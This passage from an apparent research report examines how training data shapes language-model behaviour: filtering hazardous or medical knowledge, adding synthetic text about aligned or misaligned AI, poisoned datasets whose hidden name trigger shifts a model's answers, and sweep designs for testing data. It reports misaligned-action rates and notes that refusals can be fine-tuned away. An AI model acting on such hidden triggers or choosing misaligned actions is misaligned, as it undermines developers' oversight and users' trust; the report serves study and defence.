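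Another difference between the two kinds of filter appeared only after Rathi and Radford further trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and rarely refused other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

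It's less clear how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. In *DETER* (2026), by contrast, a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such text. The difference may come mostly from the tests. A model can lower its loss by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, but answering questions takes particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues also showed that a filtered model can still use a hazardous passage that someone puts in the prompt.

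There is very little evidence from frontier models. OpenAI has said that it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But O'Brien and colleagues noted that no developer had given precise details of how much it removed or how it judged the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models need more thorough filtering and whether they could work out dangerous capabilities from harmless text. Falling critical shares give reason to worry that larger models do need more thorough filtering, since they may learn from the few documents that a filter misses.

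### Adding or removing text about AI

Some researchers suspect that models misbehave partly because their training data describes AI systems misbehaving. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on data filtered to remove most text about AI, which made up about 9% of the data. Two others were trained with that text included, plus synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

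The models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each of several thousand scenarios. Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time, the filtered model 30.9%, and the model with positive documents 9.2%. Adding positive text lowered the rate far more than filtering did. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but the models ranked in the same order on questions with no matching documents, at 39.6%, 21.7% and 5.9%.

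Guessing would score 50% on this test, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% may reflect indifference between the options more than a preference. The evidence for the effect of positive text comes from only two doses, none and 1%, with one seed each, so we can't tell whether 0.1% would do as well or 5% would do worse.

The experiment directly tests whether effects add up. Filtering alone lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 13.8 points and positive text alone lowered it by 35.5, so adding the two effects predicts a rate of −4.6%, which is impossible. The model with both scored 4.2%. Multiplying odds gives a better prediction than adding percentages. Filtering multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by 0.55 and positive text by 0.13, which together predict 5.3%. But this method also fails when the positive text comes at the very end of training. The rate was then 0.9% without filtering and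 2.8% with it, so filtering went from helpful to slightly harmful, though with single runs the difference could be noise.

Text about misbehaving AI gives a stranger result. There are three doses of this text, counting the filtered model as a low dose. The last row of the table shows results after fine-tuning and DPO, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| | Text about AI removed | Unfiltered | About 1% misalignment text added |
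|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 30.9% | 44.7% | 50.8% |
| After post-training | 27.7% | 33.5% | 20.9% |

The curve rises when measured before post-training but has a peak when measured after it. Tice and colleagues cite the 4chan experiment as a possible explanation, since a model that has seen more of an unwanted behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The comparison is imprecise because the filter removed all kinds of text about AI and the added documents were synthetic. The result also depends on when the model sees the misalignment text. When that text came only in the last tenth of training, the rate after post-training was 42.3%, well above the unfiltered model's.

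A developer who tested only the base model would have overestimated the harm of spreading misalignment text through pretraining. But a developer who relied on the post-trained model's results might add such text late in training and make the model worse.

### Approving a dataset after testing it alone

Suppose a company buys a fine-tuning dataset, trains a model on it, finds nothing wrong and adds it to a larger mixture. If the dataset were the poisoned number lists, the company would have approved data that later makes the model give most of its answers to one user in German. Even when testing the final model, the company would miss this trait unless the test included the name Michael.

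Testing a dataset alone can also overstate its effect in a mixture. Training data containing bad advice can make a model misaligned when used alone, yet have no measured effect when it makes up 10% of a mixture. Testing a dataset alone therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its effect in a mixture.

Predicting a dataset's effects by reading it takes less compute than training on it, but so far it isn't accurate enough to replace a training run. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to predict whether fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. They scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Leading models prompted directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A method that combined a model's reading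 of the data with past results scored 0.80. For some datasets, the team took ordinary post-training data and replaced or supplemented clean examples with 10, 25 or 50% bad ones, so the benchmark can also be used to test whether forecasters respond to dose.

### When a simple comparison is good enough

Many decisions don't depend on the shape of the curve. The unsafe-image curve rises throughout, and so do most curves for harmful fine-tuning examples. If more of a source is worse at every dose, a straight-line fit may give the wrong size for the benefit of removing it, but it will correctly show that removing it helps.

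Small runs are also quite good at comparing whole datasets. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 pretraining datasets, 14 model sizes and three seeds. The ranking of datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which would be better at a billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. None of the eight methods they tried for extrapolating from several model sizes made better use of compute than this ranking.

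With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so 80% accuracy still leaves about 60 wrong choices. Some of these are harmless because the two datasets are nearly equal. Accuracy varied a lot between tests. Small runs predicted results on easy science questions well, but on one set of yes-or-no questions their predictions were barely better than chance, and prediction improved only when the researchers used partly trained models of the full target size. All ten tests measured capabilities, so we can't assume the 80% figure applies to misalignment or to behaviour that depends on a trigger.

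A possible reversal does not justify leaving dangerous knowledge in the data either. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad text can help a model control general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, but that precise technical knowledge is different because it comes from a small set of documents. The 4chan experiment fits this distinction, since the less toxic models still had more knowledge of toxicity. If weapons data had the same effect, the model would refuse more reliably but also have more knowledge of weapons, and anyone able to fine-tune it could try to remove the refusals.

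Removing knowledge after training is a poor substitute for filtering it out of the training data. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge from a trained model. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the erased knowledge took one-thirteenth as many tokens as teaching it to the filtered model, which had never seen medical tokens. For hazardous knowledge, the sensible default is to filter the data and use a sweep to decide how strictly.

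### A sweep for one decision

Suppose a developer plans to make a new kind of text 4% of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A reasonable sweep uses small models with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, each of which takes about 1% of the full run's compute. It also uses medium models with about a third of the parameters and a third of the tokens, each of which takes about 10%.

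| Purpose | Doses | Seeds per dose | Runs | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the shape of the curve (small) | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16% | 3 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Add ordinary text instead (small) | 4, 16% | 3 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Leave out another new source (small) | 0, 4% | 3 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Confirm a turn (small) | Turning point and both neighbours | 6 new | 18 | 0.18 |
| Check the effect of scale (medium) | 0, 4, 16% | 2 | 6 | 0.60 |
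| Total | | | 54 | 1.08 |

Tice and colleagues estimate that one full run at this size takes 20,000 GPU-hours and costs about $35,000, so the sweep would cost about $38,000. For a much larger model, the developer would have to shrink the proxies further and rely more on extrapolation.

The doses double at each step because the developer doesn't know where a threshold might be, and they go well above 4% in case the real share is higher than planned. If the response jumps between two doses, the developer should add one in between. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to two points between runs that differed only in their seeds. With a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two doses has a standard error of 1.6 points with three seeds per dose and 1.2 with six. Detecting a turn of two or three points therefore requires the six new seeds. If the first sweep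 shows no turn, the confirmation runs can use 4% and the doses on either side of it.

The number of repetitions has to match as well, so a small run should use only a random tenth of the documents from any scarce source. The medium runs help check this correction, which was imperfect in the Wikipedia experiments.

The developer should test every model before and after the planned post-training, using

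- ordinary prompts;
- adversarial prompts;
- prompts that copy the format, names and topics of the new data;
- for hazardous knowledge, questions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning on hazardous text.

These tests require post-trained copies of every model, but post-training is short. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the main stage of post-training used about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for pretraining.

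If the new text will come only at the end of training, the developer can start every run from the same full-size checkpoint and doesn't need to extrapolate across model sizes. Adding a billion tokens and then post-training takes about 1% of the compute of a full run, so the 18 runs of the first sweep take about a sixth. The result would not apply to the same text spread throughout pretraining.

Fine-tuning runs take little enough compute that a developer can test a dataset at shares from 0 to 100% of the training mixture. The developer should repeat part of that sweep with ten times as many total examples to find out whether the response depends on the share of bad examples or their number.
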